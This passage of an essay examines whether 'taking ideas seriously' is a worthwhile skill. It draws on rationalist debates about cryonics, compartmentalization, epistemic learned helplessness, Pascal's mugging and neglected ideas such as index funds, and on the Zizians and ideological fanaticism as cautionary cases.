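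In *Jono's Shortform*, Jono drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fear. Jono thought catastrophe was likely and that working against it would barely change the odds, so Jono considered a career in cryonics instead.

The surveys match Randall's impression that sign-ups hadn't become rarer. In 2022, the median guess for when the singularity will arrive (the point at which technological progress becomes explosively fast) was earlier than the 25th-percentile guess in 2016. Sign-ups were still at 5% in 2024. But the survey counts all current members, including people who signed up long before they worried about AI, so the sign-up rate would change slowly even if people were changing their minds.

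AI also makes it harder to tell why someone hasn't signed up for cryonics. The survey's probability question excludes global catastrophes, so a person's beliefs about AI can remove their reasons for signing up while their answer stays at 20%. By Alexander's standard, someone who gives that answer, wants to live for centuries and doesn't sign up is failing to take an idea seriously. But by 2025, that person might have declined because they were acting on their beliefs about AI.

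## Is taking ideas seriously a skill worth having?

A person who declines cryonics because of their beliefs about AI can still be taking ideas seriously in the original sense of the phrase. In *Taking Ideas Seriously*, Will Newsome (2010) described a person's beliefs as a web, and taking a new idea seriously as carrying the change it makes in one belief through all the beliefs connected to it. The best example he could think of was losing one's religion, because people who stop believing in God have to rethink many other things.

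Compartmentalization stops a change in one belief from spreading to others. Newsome thought people do it automatically, and that the average scientist keeps separate sets of beliefs about science, politics and religion. He contrasted this with Yudkowsky, who saw at once, on first reading about the singularity, that it affected everything else he believed. Almost anyone else, Newsome wrote, would have thought "Wow, that's pretty neat!" and gone on to study string theory.

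Most of Newsome's definition is about thinking. He wanted people to look for contradictions between a new idea and what they already believe, to notice when the idea concerns something they know nothing about, and to work out what would follow if it were true and if it were false. His last requirement is the main one that deals with action. It asks people to recognize when being right or wrong about an idea would drastically change what is worth doing.

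Luise, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides taking ideas seriously into two steps. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.) The first is to update every belief connected to an idea, even if you end up believing something weird, and the second is to act on the result. Someone who accepts that animals can suffer might conclude that veganism is good, and then eat fewer animal products. Many people never draw that conclusion, and many others draw it but keep eating meat.

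Alexander's comparison could measure only the second step, and only for one belief. Newsome, for example, listed cryonics among the ideas that LessWrong and society should take more seriously, but he also listed the irrationality of cryonics for him personally among the ideas he had been too slow to take seriously. In a footnote, he said he should write about reasons for people under 30 not to sign up, which would require explaining when he expected the singularity. In the survey, someone who reasoned this way would look just like someone who had never thought about the question.

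Newsome later withdrew the essay. A note at the top now reads "I, the author, no longer endorse this post", and he gave his reasons in March 2012 in *Posts I repent of*. In August 2022, a commenter under Alexander's survey post quoted the sentence linking to Newsome's essay and flagged that "the author no longer endorses this post." The commenter was referring to Newsome's essay, not to Alexander's finding.

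Even the original essay came with a warning that taking certain ideas seriously can be bad for your mental health. One commenter said this had happened to several people on LessWrong. Another, who had lost their faith around the time of their university exams, described sitting in the exam room silently mouthing prayers out of habit, stopping, then forgetting and starting again. Newsome had written that he sometimes wished he'd had such an experience. The commenter told him it was not something to want, and that nobody can update a whole web of beliefs at once, because the connected beliefs and habits keep turning up one at a time.

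### Should minds have compartments?

Another commenter objected to the whole project, arguing that human thought has compartments for the same reason warships do, to limit the spread of damage. The example was *Darwin's Black Box*, in which the biochemist Michael Behe argues that gradual evolution can't explain the machinery inside cells. The commenter thought a layperson could demolish the book's arguments in five minutes, and that Behe would have avoided a gross professional error if he had said "I have faith in God" and kept his faith out of his biochemistry. The commenter added that probably every intelligent person holds at least one idea that would do damage if they took it seriously.

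One reader replied that Behe had torn down only half of the wall between his religion and his science, because he let his belief in God influence his science but not the reverse. That's a good diagnosis, but it doesn't help Behe much, because someone who removes the wall has to weigh the two sets of beliefs against each other correctly, and people with a badly mistaken belief are often the least able to do that.

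Other readers used the ship analogy to argue against the commenter. Compartments are a bad idea if small holes are very common and the crew never repairs a hole that floods only one compartment. Similarly, people may never correct a mistaken belief if they never compare it with anything else they know. One reader argued that a warship also has to fight, and that a crew that can't share information will waste its torpedoes on the same few enemies. This reader also thought that compartments make people easy to manipulate. If your political beliefs and your logical thinking would lead you to different decisions, other people can choose which one you make by presenting the situation in political or logical terms.

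These replies are convincing about thinking but less so about acting. You can let all your beliefs inform one another and still be slow to do anything drastic as a result. Another commenter made a similar point: "Don't take ideas seriously unless you can take uncertainty seriously." People tend to be too confident in their beliefs, and too confident that this confidence is justified. Ignoring strange ideas is a crude way to compensate, but the commenter thought it better than nothing.

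### Alexander's case against his own skill

In January 2013, a year before the LessWrong post about cryonics, Alexander published *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* on his old blog. A friend in business had complained of being unable to hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if you don't like it. Alexander nodded along, but a few hours later he decided that believing arguments this way would be "the worst idea ever."

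Alexander learned from reading pseudohistory not to trust his own sense of being convinced about ancient history. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who drastically rewrote the history of the ancient world, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. At least some arguments that seemed practically proven to him therefore had to be false. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say, even when he can't answer the argument against them.

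Alexander called this the correct Bayesian response, meaning the one that follows from the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × (chance it would sound convincing if true ÷ chance it would sound convincing if false).

Suppose that one strange theory in a hundred is true, and that 90% of the true ones sound convincing. If 90% of the false ones also sound convincing to you, then hearing a convincing argument should leave your estimate that the theory is true at 1%. An expert who is fooled by only 9% of the false ones is ten times as likely to be convinced by a true theory as by a false one, and should move from 1% to about 9%. The same argument can therefore be good evidence for an expert and no evidence for a layperson, though the expert should still think the theory is probably wrong.

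His remark in the survey post about people who fall for proofs that 1 = 2 is a short version of the same argument. The best-known proof starts by assuming that *a* = *b* and, after some harmless algebra, arrives at

(*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*).

Canceling (*a* − *b*) from both sides leaves *a* + *b* = *b*. Since *a* and *b* are equal, 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1. But *a* − *b* is zero, so canceling it means dividing by zero. Someone who can't find this error should still reject the conclusion, and can confirm by counting that 1 isn't 2. Cryonics is harder to judge because nobody can check yet whether it works. Someone who can't judge the technical case has to rely on how convincing it sounds or on what scientists think, and most scientists are skeptical.

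This gives the newcomers a better defense than Alexander gave them. He wrote that if he hears a good argument about the Bronze Age, he will say it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. Someone with the same habit might write 21% on a survey because the case for cryonics sounded fairly good, but sensibly spend no money on it. Alexander's figures don't show whether a respondent is like this or like Goofus, who believes the number and ignores it.

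In an essay written before the survey post, Alexander argued that taking ideas seriously is a terrible idea for 99% of people, 99% of the time. He thought it should at least be the last skill they learn, after all the skills that help them tell which ideas are correct. He kept both claims when he reposted the essay in 2019, after the survey post, which had the opposite emphasis.

The two positions are compatible. In the survey post, Alexander wrote that progress depends on somebody taking new ideas seriously, and in the essay he was glad that some people never learn to be helpless, since only they can discover that something basic and unquestionable is wrong. Rationalists could be among those people, as long as they learn to judge ideas before acting on them. The survey can't show whether they have learned this, because nobody knows whether 15% is a better estimate than 21%.

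Even the smartest people Alexander knows refuse to act on some arguments, and he thinks this is to their credit. One of his examples is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely you think the reward is, the stranger can name one large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Alexander had never heard a coherent argument against this, or met anyone who lived by it. The rule for signing up for cryonics, *p* × *V* > *C*, has the same weakness. Under that rule, someone who treats *V* as practically infinite should sign up even if *p* is one in a billion.

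Some of his readers thought he had given up too easily. One no longer feared charlatans. When a claim was interesting but strange, this reader checked Wikipedia and read one scholarly paper, then read several more and asked experts if the matter was still unclear. You don't have to know a field to notice an arithmetic error or a study with only 15 subjects. Another reader replied that they knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as self-aware and confident and thought global warming was a hoax.

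A third reader thought that ordinary people already distrust arguments too much, to the point that some would say these people are killing themselves by not signing up for cryonics. This reader would have accepted more homeopaths and terrorists in return for a more rational population. Alexander expected this to be a terrible trade, with many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who benefited, though neither he nor the reader had any figures.

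### Has acting on neglected ideas paid off?

If the skill is valuable, its supporters should be able to point to people who have benefited from it. The commenter who asked Alexander for real cases wanted, among other things, evidence that rationalists act on the idea more often than other people and do better as a result. Cryonics can't provide evidence of that benefit until someone who was preserved is revived.

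Index funds are the strongest of the examples Alexander offered. A reader with a PhD in economics confirmed that ordinary investors should buy them, as long as the fees are low. The commenter who had asked for examples agreed that index funds were a good idea many people neglect, but pointed out that nobody had shown that rationalists buy them more often or earn more money, and suggested asking about this on the next survey.

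Bitcoin is a more dramatic example but a less convincing one. One reader asked whether the people who got rich from it were any different from those who picked lucky stocks in 1997 and sold them in time. A defender replied that mainstream markets ignored Bitcoin early on and no index fund could include it, so a person could buy both Bitcoin and index funds without contradiction. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the early buyers were more than lucky. Another commenter had kept a long record of explicit predictions about Bitcoin, which implied that buying it was a very good bet at every stage, but had made far less money than the predictions justified. This commenter, who was evidently quite comfortable with probabilities, is the clearest real-life Goofus in the discussion.

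Alexander's remaining example was occasionally using modafinil, a prescription drug for excessive sleepiness that some healthy people take to stay alert. He admitted that it counts only if people usually avoid the drug for irrational reasons, rather than because they want different things. The commenter who had asked for examples had read about modafinil and still wasn't sure that taking it was a good idea.

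Other readers gave duller examples, one of which may be the best of all. A former computer salesman had begged customers to back up their data. They smiled and nodded, then came back with a failed hard drive and no backup, and paid absurd sums to recover their files. Readers disagreed about why the customers hadn't listened. One thought they had known about the danger but procrastinated, while another thought they only imagined afterwards that they had known. Someone else said the post had persuaded them to copy their short stories to a DVD, which took less than five minutes.

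But backups and index funds are standard expert advice, so a person who distrusts clever arguments and listens to experts will end up with both. These examples show that acting on good advice helps, which Alexander's critics never denied. To show that acting on *unusual* ideas helps, he would need a list of such ideas compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out, and he would have to count all the failures.

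One reader doubted that untrained people lack the skill. This reader had known people who gave up their microwave ovens after hearing that microwaved water kills plants, threw out their plastic dishes after a health scare in the media, or spent a lot of time thinking positive thoughts because they had heard it would make them successful. All of them worked out what an idea meant for their lives and acted on it, as Gallant did, so they needed better ideas rather than more willingness to act.

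Someone replied that the microwave story sounds like ordinary science to a person who knows little science, while cryonics seems weird, gross and unnatural. If that's right, most people readily act on ideas that feel normal. The experienced members would then differ mainly in what they find normal, as the conformity explanation suggests.

### The abolitionists and the Zizians

Taking ideas seriously has higher stakes when the ideas are moral. Ozymandias (2025), in *Taking Ideas Seriously (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, called it the most dangerous of the effective altruist beliefs covered in that series of essays. Most people don't consistently act on what they believe. They may believe that anyone who doesn't accept Jesus will go to Hell, yet skip church to take the kids to soccer, or teach a class on the moral necessity of veganism and then buy a bacon cheeseburger. They get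 about the same results as everyone around them, while the results for people who live by their arguments depend on whether they reasoned correctly.

To show the danger of taking ideas seriously, ozymandias pointed to the Zizians, an extremist splinter group of rationalists and effective altruists that has been linked to eight deaths. According to the essay, members followed a theory of decision-making under which they should always escalate in response to threats, including those from the law, and they ended up in a shootout with police. People who do what everyone else does will never do worse than their society, but they will never do better either. The essay's example of doing better was the abolition of slavery, which would never have happened if nobody took ideas seriously.

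The historian Christopher Brown argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition was far from inevitable, and the interview covered the part played by the Quakers and by individual "heroes". This supports the claim that committed people mattered. But Brown also thought the movement needed an unusual combination of political, social and religious circumstances, so being right and willing to act may not have been enough.

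Taking ideas seriously can also lead to far more than eight deaths. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 essay that links to Newsome's, attributes 174 million deaths since 1800 to fanatical movements and regimes, or 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period. It defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. Strong conviction alone doesn't meet this definition. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

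Suppose acting on an argument does a certain amount of good if the argument is right and 100 times as much harm if it is wrong. Then you should act only if you are more than 99% sure it is right. Fanatics are always that sure about their moral theory, while people who admit to ordinary doubt almost never are.

The essay also complicates the comparison with warships. Fanatical regimes have sometimes done well by keeping their ideology out of fields they needed for power, which the essay calls "pragmatic compartmentalization". Nazi Germany's nuclear program failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", but the regime still built the V-2 rocket. In such cases, the compartments protect the people who hold the bad idea and make them more dangerous to everyone else.

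Ozymandias proposed continuing to take ideas seriously, but within limits. The simplest limit is a list of things you won't do whatever the argument, such as murder. A second is to allow that your moral views may be wrong, and to avoid actions that would be terrible on one plausible view and neutral on another. A third is to take it as a sign that something has gone wrong when an argument's conclusion is both speculative, because it rests on long chains of theory, and fanatical, because it demands all of your resources even when success is unlikely. The more speculative a claim is, the fewer resources anyone should devote to it. By this standard, very few people should work on trading with infinite aliens, however good the philosophical argument for it, whereas effective altruists have put a larger share of their resources into AI risk as it has become more concrete.

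These limits would have stopped the Zizians if the group had accepted them. But people who follow arguments wherever they lead can also argue themselves out of a limit, so a limit works only for someone who refuses to reopen the question every time they hear a clever argument against it, which is a mild form of Alexander's learned helplessness.

Cryonics passes all three tests fairly easily. It is speculative, but signing up requires a limited sum of money and some paperwork, and if it fails, the loss falls mostly on the person who signed up and their heirs.
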